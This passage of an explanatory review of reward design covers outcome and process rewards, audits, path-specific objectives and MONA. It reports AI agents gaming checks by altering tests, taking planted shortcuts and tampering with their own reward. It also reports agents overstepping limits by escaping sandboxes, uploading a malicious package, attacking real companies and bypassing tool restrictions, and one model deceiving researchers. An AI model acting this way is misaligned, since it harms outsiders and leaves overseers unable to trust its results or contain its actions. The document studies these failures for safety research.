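The agent could instead stay in the second region permanently and earn w₂, or alternate between the base and the first region and earn (w₀ + w₁)/2. The mixture does at least as well as both only if w₂ equals (w₀ + w₁)/2. The same reasoning about the other region requires w₁ to equal (w₀ + w₂)/2, so all three numbers must be equal. But then every schedule earns the same, including one that never visits the second region. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show that fixed rewards fail for a wider class of goals about how often an agent visits each state.

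Memory helps here too. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expand the state to include weights that rise when the agent neglects a region and fall when it has done enough there. The agent then switches between regions and meets the requirement in the long run.

Limits on averages also break the independence condition, which says that mixing two plans with the same third plan must not reverse their order. Suppose a clinic lets an agent skip a second check in up to half of its cases. Working carefully is worth 1 per case, and skipping the check is worth 2 because it saves time. The clinic ranks always being careful above always skipping, because always skipping breaks its rule. Mixing each plan half and half with careful work leaves the first worth 1. The second now skips the check in half of the cases, which the clinic allows, and is worth 1.5, so the clinic prefers it. Because the order reverses,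 no single fixed reward captures the clinic's preferences in full. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) suggests that people can often specify a problem most easily with several objectives, one to maximise and the others as limits.

### The same behaviour for different reasons

Even a complete record of behaviour leaves out why the agent behaved as it did. The two bomber pilots who fly identical raids with different aims produce the same trajectory, so they earn the same reward.

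Abel and colleagues include a case of this kind, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so no reward can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues rule out such a preference by assuming that anyone who compares two policies cares only about the histories they produce, which excludes people who care what an agent *would* have done.

A scorer can get round this by testing the two pilots in a case where they would act differently, such as a raid on a factory beside empty houses. This works only when different reasons lead to different behaviour in some case the scorer can observe. A scorer could also ask the agent to write down its reasons and add them to the record, but that would reward what the agent writes rather than its actual reasons. Abel and colleagues leave open whether rewards can produce the right kind of thinking as well as the right behaviour.

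### Prohibitions turn into prices

Some people object to a route so strongly that they would accept no benefit in exchange. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents, shows what happens when a designer tries to express this with a penalty. Suppose an action brings a gain G, but with probability ε it breaks the rule and brings a penalty M instead. Its expected reward is

(1 − ε)G − εM,

which is positive whenever ε < G/(G + M). With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 99, the action pays if the risk is below 1%. Raising the penalty to 9,999 lowers the threshold to one in 10,000, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. A designer who knew the smallest risk the agent could ever face could choose a penalty to outweigh it, but designers seldom know that. *SARC* adds that very large penalties make the reward signal numerically unstable, and so proposes to enforce absolute rules outside the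 reward, in the system around the agent.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proves that a fixed penalty is enough to deter an agent that knows for certain which actions break the rule, provided that there is a limit to what the agent can gain. Without that limit, a large enough gain will outweigh any fixed penalty.

An absolute prohibition breaks the continuity condition, which requires that a small enough chance of the worst result always be worth taking for the best one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on an older result about preferences without continuity. Such preferences may need a reward made of two numbers instead of one. The agent compares the first number, here the risk of breaking the rule, and considers the second only if the first is tied. This avoids the problem Abe had with infinite penalties, because the agent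 now prefers smaller risks to larger ones. But if every action carries a slightly different risk, ties never occur, and the agent will give up any amount of useful work to reduce the risk slightly. A designer could ignore small differences in risk, but would then be accepting some violations.

### A worked example with audits

Suppose an agent has to fix a faulty program and gets a reward of 1 if the program then passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The program passes 60% of the time if the agent repairs it honestly and 95% of the time if the agent alters the tests. The expected rewards are 0.60 and 0.95, so the outcome reward favours altering the tests.

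Rad and colleagues' model predicts the effect of training from the chance that a good attempt earns the reward minus the chance that a bad one does. Training makes bad attempts rarer if this difference is positive and dominant if it is negative. Here the difference is 0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35, so the model predicts that bad attempts will become dominant. When Rad and colleagues trained a small language model to write Python code using artificially corrupted rewards, its accuracy improved or declined as the sign of the difference predicted.

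Now suppose that an auditor checks the agent's work, catches 10% of alterations, and imposes a penalty P each time, whether or not the program passes. Honest repair scores more if

0.60 > 0.95 − 0.10P
0.10P > 0.35
P > 3.5.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly flag 2% of honest repairs, the condition becomes

0.60 − 0.02P > 0.95 − 0.10P
0.08P > 0.35
P > 4.375.

In general, the penalty has to exceed 0.35 divided by the difference between the two flagging rates. If auditors flag honest repairs as often as alterations, no penalty works. A weak audit can also fail because the penalty it needs is large enough to discourage honest work.

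| Alterations caught | Honest repairs wrongly flagged | Penalty must exceed | Expected reward for honest repair at that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 3.5 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 2% | 4.375 | 0.51 |
| 5% | 2% | 11.67 | 0.37 |
| 3% | 2% | 35 | −0.10 |

In the last row, an agent will leave the program alone if doing so earns it 0. Reducing the penalty would make altering the tests better than honest repair, and increasing it would make honest repair even worse.

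The designer might prefer to withhold the reward from any agent caught altering the tests, without adding a penalty. With a 10% chance of being caught, altering the tests would still earn 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 on average. Assuming no false alarms, the audit would have to catch more than about 37% of alterations for honest repair to earn more.

### Expressed, observed, learned and kept

The calculation shows that a reward can express an objection to altering tests, because a penalty above 4.375 puts the two methods in the right order. Alterations can also be observed, though only one in ten is detected. These are facts about the reward, and they don't guarantee that training will produce an agent that leaves the tests alone.

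The agent also has to learn the distinction, and a single score at the end may give it very little information. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) considers an agent that learns from a fixed collection of past attempts, each labelled a success only if every step was right. In the worst case, the number of attempts it needs doubles with each extra step, so a twenty-step procedure requires on the order of a million.

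An agent may also learn a different rule from the one the designer intended, if both earn the same rewards. Suppose the only alteration it tried during training was deleting tests. "Never alter the tests" and "never delete a test" would then have scored equally well, so the rewards would not have favoured the first, which the designer intended.

Finally, the distinction has to hold as the agent keeps searching for higher scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that how often a scorer makes errors matters less than whether the agent can find and repeat them. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions, and a model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In another, the scorer wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and the share of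 correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with correct rewards. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

So an audit that catches 10% of alterations at random may be safer than one that catches 90% but always misses the same kind. With a penalty of 5 and false alarms on 2% of honest repairs, the random audit gives honest repair an expected reward of 0.50 and alteration 0.45. Under the other audit, the kind of alteration that is always missed gets the full 0.95 however large the penalty is, because the penalty is never applied to it.

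An agent can exploit such a gap only if it sometimes tries the right kind of alteration. In the model by Rad and colleagues, training can't reinforce a method the agent never uses. This makes weak agents less likely than strong ones to learn to exploit the gap, and Gupta and Joshi report models too weak to produce the answers that would have fooled their scorer. Nearly all the training studies they cover used one family of fairly small models, mostly on mathematics, so it is uncertain how far the pattern extends to agents doing long tasks.

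### The case for rewarding results

Despite these limits, a designer can have good reasons to score only the result. Anyone who scores the route has to say which routes are acceptable, and may leave out good ones that nobody thought of. *TIER* (2026), a method for training agents to combine software tools, gives the example of a task with two independent parts, which an agent can do in either order. A scorer who compares each attempt with a single reference solution will mark down one of the orders, even though both are valid. In *TIER*'s experiments, rewards of that kind collapsed on longer tasks because they penalised valid alternatives. Rewards for the final answer alone also failed there, because they gave too little feedback. *TIER* therefore rewards any sequence of valid tool calls that run successfully and lead to the right answer.

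Rewarding the result can also teach a good route without describing it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a puzzle in which a model is given the shuffled links of two separate chains and has to find the end of the chain that contains a given point. The model can't produce the answer in a single step. With suitable training data, rewarding only the final answer provably leads it to follow the chain link by link, because that is how to get the answer. But rewarding the result doesn't teach a model to avoid a route that works better than the honest one, such as altering the tests.

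Many bad routes also leave traces in the final state. An agent that has altered a test leaves behind a changed file, which a scorer can compare with the original. Better still, the scorer can keep a copy of the tests that the agent can't reach and run that copy instead. Both methods examine only the result. With the second, an agent that alters its own copy and repairs nothing earns 0, because the faulty program still fails the original tests, while honest repair earns 0.60 without any audit.

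There is some evidence that such repairs work. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which hardening the programs that score agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the agents completed as many tasks as before. But most of this evidence comes from testing finished agents. Training puts more pressure on a scorer because the agent can keep trying until it finds any remaining gap.

Hardening a test suite works because the designer wants a working program, and altering the tests is bad largely because it hides a broken one. A better check of the result therefore removes most of the problem with the route. The fund-raiser's lie is different because the hospital does have its 500 dollars. If the fund-raiser made the appeal by telephone and nobody recorded the call, the accounts will be the same as after an honest appeal, however carefully anyone checks them.

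## What AI agents do when the result is scored

How often agents cheat on scored tasks is hard to measure because an honest success and a dishonest one can leave the same record. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using programming tasks that no honest agent can pass.

### Coding tasks with no honest solution

The researchers began with two established sets of programming problems. LiveCodeBench tasks involve writing single functions, and SWE-bench tasks involve repairing real software projects with many files. Each task has a written specification of what the program should do and a set of tests that check it. The researchers used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the specification. In the *one-off* version, one expected answer is wrong. For example, one task is to write a function that counts certain whole numbers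 between 10 and 20. The correct count is two, but the altered test requires three. In the *conflicting* version, the tests require both the right answer and a wrong one.

The standard instructions forbade agents to change the tests and told them to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. But agents working on SWE-bench could open and edit the test files, and all agents had several attempts, with feedback on failed tests. An agent that obeys the instructions scores 0%, so Zhong and colleagues call an agent's pass rate its *cheating rate*.

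On the 349 SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions of the same tasks, but on only 2.9% of the one-off versions of the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect on cheating rates, as the table shows for tasks with conflicting tests.

| Tasks | Instructions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
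|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Follow the specification and don't change the tests | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench | The same, but stop and report any faulty test | 1% |
| SWE-bench | Looser wording | 66% |
| SWE-bench | Stricter wording | 54% |
| SWE-bench | Stricter wording, plus a way to hand the task to a human | 9% |

The loosest wording told agents to follow the specification *and* pass all the tests, but they couldn't do both. GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions left out the order to pass the tests, which suggests they weren't merely choosing between two conflicting orders. The strictest wording lowered o3's rate only to 33%.

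In the last row of the table, an agent could end the task by submitting a phrase to ask for a human. This option also cut o3's cheating rate on SWE-bench from 49% to 12%, though it had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore seems to have happened because they had no accepted way to fail.

The cheats are objectionable for different reasons. In one task, a test wrongly required two objects to be different, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote it to require that they be the same. The new test may well have been right, but the agent had no permission to change it, just as the company had no permission to cross the Jacques' field. When a test required one value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 wrote code that made the value count as equal to *any* text. That makes the program worse, so a user would object to the result as well as the method.

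These rates describe agents that must either cheat or fail, so they don't show how often agents cheat when an honest solution exists. But agents also tried to cheat on the original, solvable tasks. The researchers had another model flag suspicious passes on those tasks, and most of the flagged passes they checked by hand were attempts to cheat.

### Shortcuts and the models of 2026

Later tests offer both an honest solution and a shortcut. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), agents can skip a verification step, infer an answer from information stored near the task, or tamper with functions that affect the score. Across thirteen models, the rate of such shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In 72% of the cases where an agent took a shortcut, it wrote out a reason, often presenting the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

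Models that almost never cheated did so more often on harder versions of the tasks. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution stays within reach. *ImpossibleBench* found that agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. The two results are compatible because an impossible task has no honest solution for added difficulty to put out of reach, but an agent may still need to understand a complicated program before it can cheat.

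*BAITBENCH* (2026) found far more cheating. It gave seven leading agents artificial data-analysis tasks with planted shortcuts, and judged that 57.1% of runs ended in reward hacking. Prompts that drew attention to valid methods reduced that rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents frequently submitted results they had recognised as invalid, so many of these runs weren't honest mistakes. *BAITBENCH* describes its figure as a lower bound on how often agents will take such shortcuts when they are available. That holds only for shortcuts as easy to find as the planted ones, which may be less common in ordinary work.

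It isn't clear whether newer models cheat less. According to hugobowne's *Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests on Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, less than any of its predecessors, and on 20.0% when a prompt told it not to. But *CheatBench* (2026), which hides clues to the answer in tasks such as protein design and working out where a photograph was taken, found the opposite among other companies' models. The older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer models may have found more because they search better, but they also used a larger share of the clues they found.

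### Right answers with wrong reasons

Agents can also reach a correct result by poor reasoning without meaning to cheat. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in two kinds of task. In mathematics, models almost never combined a right answer with invalid reasoning. But when they had to judge which of two replies was better, they often picked the right one for a bad reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 26.1% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 33.6%, and a smaller model built for such judgements 44.2%.

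In one example, a model compared two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and preferred the first for its better structure. A human critic also preferred the first, but mainly because the second contained historical errors, which the model had missed.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference by the number of possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly, and so answers correctly, on a share *s* of questions, and guesses at random on the rest. If each question has *k* possible answers, the share of its correct answers that come from guessing is

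((1 − s)/k) / (s + (1 − s)/k).

Let *s* be 0.6. With two options, the model gets 60 of every 100 questions right by sound reasoning and another 20 by guessing, so a quarter of its correct answers are guesses. If the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, guessing adds 0.04 correct answers to the 60, and fewer than one correct answer in a thousand is a guess.

An outcome reward is therefore better evidence about the reasoning when there are many possible answers. With two options, a guess earns the reward half the time. Sound reasoning still earns more on average, so under Rad and colleagues' model, training should still favour it. But in this example, a quarter of the rewards would go to attempts without sound reasoning.

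The scoring may explain part of the measured gap. For mathematics, another model checked whether each solution was valid. For comparisons, it checked whether the reasons matched a human critic's, so a sound reason that the critic hadn't mentioned could count as flawed. The best versions of this check were right about nine times in ten on a sample of just 49 judgements that people had labelled.

Having many possible answers also doesn't stop an agent from looking up the right one. An impossible programming task has endless wrong solutions, and no agent would pass it by luck. GPT-5 still passed many such tasks because it could read the tests. The mathematics result is good evidence against lucky guessing, but it doesn't show that outcome rewards are safe wherever answers are hard to guess.

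### Agents that left the exercise

According to Willison (2026), an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 inside a *sandbox*, a sealed computer environment. It broke out and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to get the solutions.

The episode prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, or tried to, during *capture-the-flag* exercises. In these exercises, a model has to retrieve a secret piece of data, the flag, from a fictional target. The instructions did not specify which systems the model could attack. They stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

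In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter a security company's database. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

The researchers tested that explanation by rerunning the model from points in the record with the evidence altered. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, recognising that the company was real but assuming that the exercise covered it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised this.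 The two models had broken similar rules, and the difference in how they treated evidence showed only when the circumstances changed, just as the two bomber pilots could be told apart only if the houses were empty.

Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise's intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

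In these incidents, people would object to the harm done to outsiders as well as to the route. But a scorer who checked only for the flag would miss both the break-ins and the harm to a security company, just as one who checked only the result would miss the fund-raiser's lie.

In less serious cases, the objection is mostly that the agent lacked permission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts a series of these cases into four categories. In two, Claude got around restrictions. It reached data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. In a third, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and in a fourth, it submitted sensitive forms on real websites. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government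 websites* (2026) describes one such form, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects.

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back because of the model's conduct. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

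### How common the serious cases are

Serious incidents are rare among the runs Anthropic has examined. Its first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found six runs that had led to incidents. In August the company scanned some transcripts that the first search had missed and found one more incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same incidents again, but no others as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that in recent tests inside its own sandbox software, the company found no model breaking out to reach outside resources, though some models made use of configuration errors.

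But in most of those runs, the model probably didn't have to choose between breaking a rule and failing. When Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Of the newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In a separate set of tasks that no model could finish without going outside its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

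The first set of figures probably overstates the danger. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. A model that attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake harms nobody, but Mythos 5 had been just as ready to call the real internet a simulation.

### Whether rewards for results are to blame

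None of these tests alone shows that outcome rewards caused the behaviour. The agents in *ImpossibleBench* had finished training and received no reward for passing. They may have learned from earlier rewards to treat a passing test as the goal, but they may also have learned the behaviour from human programmers' code, or misread what the user wanted.

Comparisons between models give some support to the first explanation. Thaman associates reinforcement learning with much more reward hacking, based on a comparison between DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had a reward hacking rate of 13.9%, and a model with a rate of 0.6%. But two models can differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

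Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence from an experiment in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. They trained a large Claude model by reinforcement learning on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments in which they knew agents could cheat. The model learned to cheat, and its misbehaviour then spread to other settings. In simulated exercises it broke out of its sandbox, stole login details and attacked outside companies to get an answer key, even after describing the companies' systems as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

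The experiment shows that rewards that can be won by cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that they produced the incidents of 2026. The researchers chose environments with known flaws, which companies try to find and remove, and the researchers call reward hacking only a "plausible risk factor". In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic found that a model trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. None of eight ordinary Claude models ever did, including Mythos 5, which had behaved badly in many other tests.

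Qi and colleagues report that the trained model appeared well behaved in tests with no obvious grader or no bad action that would earn a high reward. It seems to have learned to pursue the score within a task by almost any route, rather than to cause harm for its own sake.

Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its *biased reasoning*, its habit of interpreting evidence or rules in whatever way let it continue. Some of the findings fit an explanation based on outcome rewards very well. In one training task, the model wrote that closing and restarting a program by force was technically a violation, but that the grading depended on the final state of the file. Similar reasoning, that the tests wouldn't check for something, appeared in 42.1% of the training episodes that a classifier had flagged for biased reasoning.

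However, the share of episodes with mild biased reasoning fell from 3.4% early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0% late in it, and stayed roughly level for three of the other four models Anthropic examined. If rewards were strengthening the habit, it should have become more common during training. The company found no single root cause. It suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models try to leave their sandboxes more than others, but says it has not confirmed this.

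The behavior may have other causes. Much of a model's training takes place in simulations, which may teach it to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. Anthropic also thinks it was a mistake to omit some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure from Mythos 5's training, so the trouble may have come partly from what the training didn't reward.

The way training presents bad examples also affects what a model learns from them. Earlier researchers had found that models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated matters, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes work by Tan and colleagues, who trained models on the same kind of code but added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". In ordinary tests without that instruction, these models misbehaved less. One interpretation is that the instruction gave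 the models a reason for writing bad code that no longer applied once the instruction was removed.

*Conditional misalignment* found that the improvement was less complete than it looked, because other instructions brought the misbehaviour back, including harmless ones such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". The same instructions did not cause misbehaviour in a model trained on secure code. The misbehaving models learned from examples of insecure code rather than from rewards for passing tests, so the result may not apply to agents that learn to cheat from rewards.

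## Training signals that refer to the route

If the score depends only on whether the tests pass, an agent can get full marks either by repairing the program or by altering the tests. Some researchers respond by showing the scorer more of the route the agent took, so that a bad method can lower the score. Others stop the score from counting gains made by a route people object to, so that the method earns nothing even if nobody notices it.

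### Marking the working

A process reward can score a language model's working as well as its answer, as teachers often do with students. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first full comparison of process and outcome feedback on a task in ordinary language, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on primary-school arithmetic problems and had it write out its reasoning line by line.

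In outcome training, the model learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. In process training, it either imitated solutions that people had written or learned from a second model that predicted whether the steps so far were correct. The second model had learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake.

After outcome training, 23.5% of final answers were wrong, compared with 22.3% after training to imitate people's solutions. When a reward model helped to choose among 96 attempts at each problem, the error rates fell to 16.6% and 14.8%, respectively. Judging by the answers alone, there would have been little reason to pay for the extra labels.

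The models differed more in the reasoning behind their correct answers. A model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers made at least one mistake in 12.4% of the solutions that ended correctly, compared with 3.8% for a model rewarded for each step. These estimates are rough, because they come from 200 solutions per model and the people checking them often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if a mistake counts only when both checkers saw it, and rises to 22.8% if one checker is enough.

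Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model only to predict whether the final answer would be right. To their surprise, its scores matched people's judgements of the steps better than they matched the labels it was trained on. Training with these scores as the reward reduced reasoning errors to 5.5%. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so learning to recognise correct steps helps a model predict whether the answer will be right. Altering the tests is different because that bad step makes a good result more likely.

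### Separate scores for the method and the result

An agent that shops or searches on the web can proceed in many acceptable ways, and a website can cause any of them to fail. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, therefore built the Universal Verifier, a program that gives every run two scores. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, because criteria written with information about the run tended to fit whatever the agent had done. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned on the criteria that applied. The outcome score is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

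Suppose an agent finds the right product but meets a login page before it can put the product in the cart. If it reports the problem clearly, it gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. With an outcome reward alone, it would get no reward for the report, so it would have nothing to lose by trying to get round the login. The process score gives it an accepted way to fail, and having one reduced GPT-5's cheating on impossible coding tasks. An agent still loses points for giving up after one attempt, choosing the wrong product or inventing information. An agent that stops before a purchase because the user never authorised it passes on both scores.

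The process and outcome scores do not correspond exactly to route and result. One agent was asked to compare delivery times for a car part, and it also put the part in a shopping cart. Rosset and colleagues count unrequested actions like this as an outcome failure and deduct only some of the process points.

The verifier uses the full list of actions, the agent's final answer and the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. On 140 runs, it wrongly passed 1% of those whose outcomes people had judged to be failures. Two older verifiers wrongly passed 45% and 22%.

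Rosset and colleagues also had at least two people judge each of 106 other runs, once before reading the verifier's reasoning and once after. The table gives the agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

| | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Between people, before reading the verifier's reasoning | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Between people, after reading it | 0.53 | 0.40 |
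| Between people and the verifier, before | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Between people and the verifier, after | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This holds throughout for judgments of process, but for judgments of outcome it holds only after people have read the verifier's reasoning. They may have deferred to the verifier, but there is some evidence that it showed them real mistakes. One annotator had passed a run in which the agent was looking for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions. The agent had set all the right filters, but a cheaper car was still visible in the results. The annotator admitted giving too much credit to work that looked methodical.

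People also agreed less about process than about outcome. A process reward based on their judgements will therefore reflect more disagreement, even if the verifier has all the information they had.

### Steps that only look good

If people can mistake a methodical-looking search for a successful one, an agent in training can learn to produce more searches that look methodical but fail. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a model that had to find the largest possible value of a fraction involving four positive numbers. The model assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4, but the right answer is about 0.81. Its argument was orderly and applied plausible inequalities, so a model that scores reasoning steps gave it 0.736 out of 1.

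Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) show in *VeriGate* that when training relied on such step scores alone, the scores kept rising while the share of correct answers stayed flat. The scores were also less reliable on harder problems, where many correct solutions received low marks.

Both groups of researchers respond by giving the final answer priority over step scores. Agrawal and colleagues use step scores only when every attempt at a problem has failed, which is common with hard problems. If a model succeeds with probability *p* and makes *G* independent attempts, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. With a 2% chance of success and eight attempts, that is about 85%. When all attempts fail, an outcome reward gives them the same score, so the model learns nothing from it. The step scores at least indicate which failures came closer.

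Rezaei Ravari and colleagues compare each wrong solution's score with the average for wrong solutions to the same problem. In their example the average was 0.643, so the bonus for the orderly wrong answer was based on the difference, 0.093, instead of on 0.736. A small model trained this way solved 74.9% of a standard set of problems, compared with 69.7% for outcome-only training, which used twice as many attempts per problem.

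These repairs suit mathematics, where people object to a bad step mostly because it leads to a wrong answer. They help less with the agent that alters tests. If some attempts pass and others fail, Agrawal and colleagues' method doesn't use the step scores and rewards whatever passed. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues' method adds a step score to successful attempts, so it could rank an honest success above a dishonest one. But unless the step scores carry a lot of weight, a dishonest success will still score higher than an honest failure. Someone who objects to the route itself may want the honest failure to score higher, which would require step scores that outweigh the result. Mistakes in those scores would then do more damage.

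### Gains that do not count

Another approach is to remove the incentive for bad steps without judging the steps themselves. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) designed a method for what they call *delicate* things, where a suitable reward is hard to write and deliberate pressure can easily do harm. People's political beliefs are an example. Few designers would want to specify which beliefs a news service should encourage, but they may still want to stop it from changing beliefs to get more clicks.

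The designer starts by drawing a graph of causes and effects. For an article recommender, arrows run from its choice of articles to the reader's clicks and tastes, and from those tastes to later clicks. The recommender has an incentive to control tastes if a path of arrows leads from its choice, through tastes, to its reward.

The designer then decides which paths may count, and picks a default action for comparison. The next job is to estimate how the reader's tastes would have developed under the default. Finally, the designer scores each possible action as if tastes had developed in that way, while everything else responds to the action as it normally would. If *a* is the action, ā the default and Z the reader's tastes, an ordinary reward is U(a, Z_a), and the *path-specific objective* is

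U(a, Z_ā).

Suppose a recommender can show a reader either cookery or gossip for two weeks. The reader sees 100 articles in the first week, and clicks on 50% of them if they are about cookery or 40% if they are gossip. A week of cookery pleases the reader, who comes back more often and sees 120 articles in the second week. A week of gossip doesn't increase the number of visits, but it gives the reader a taste for gossip, which raises the click rate to 90%. The default is a varied selection that doesn't change the reader's tastes.

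| | Clicks in week 1 | Clicks in week 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery, ordinary reward | 50 | 120 × 0.5 = 60 | 110 |
| Gossip, ordinary reward | 40 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 130 |
| Cookery, path-specific objective | 50 | 120 × 0.5 = 60 | 110 |
| Gossip, path-specific objective | 40 | 100 × 0.4 = 40 | 80 |

The ordinary reward favours gossip, but the path-specific objective favours cookery because it gives no credit for the 50 clicks that come from changing what the reader likes. It still credits the recommender for fitting the reader's existing tastes and for the extra visits that good service brings.

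The recommender can still respond to tastes that change for other reasons. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns it a reward of 1 and a short path earns it 10, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the agent has to evaluate the short path as if the person were still there, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long path. If the person has already fallen in, it takes the short path, even if it knocked them in by accident. Some people would also find that objectionable.

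Removing the incentive to change something doesn't protect it from damage. Suppose two weeks of cookery leave the reader bored with every other subject. The path-specific objective scores selections with tastes held at their default, so cookery still scores 110. A varied selection would prevent the damage, but if it got fewer clicks, the recommender would not choose it.

The path-specific objective had a similar result in Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's simulated recommender, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. It slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. The simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. The method is safe only for things that are *stable*, meaning that ordinary side effects are unlikely to harm them. Like the doctrine of double effect, it guards against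 harm used as a means, but it puts no limit on harm as a side effect.

The method also requires someone to choose the default and the permitted paths. If the default in the example were two weeks of gossip, the method would calculate scores as if the reader had come to love gossip anyway, and gossip would again score 130 and beat cookery. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call the decision about what is delicate a complicated ethical one. They think it acceptable for a recommender to build loyalty through good service, but a parent whose child can't put the phone down may disagree. One can reply that an ordinary reward also involves a choice, because it permits every path. Drawing the graph at least makes the designer state the choice in a form that others can dispute.

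The score is also hard to compute in practice, because it depends on what would have happened to the reader's tastes under an action the recommender did not take. Over several steps, designers generally can't learn this from experiments, so they have to calculate it in a simulation or make further assumptions.

### Approval in place of later results

A designer who can't draw a reliable graph could go further and cut every path that runs through later results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method of this kind. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. MONA favours it only for

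r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval, based on a forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer must make this forecast without observing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps the overseer can see the point of.

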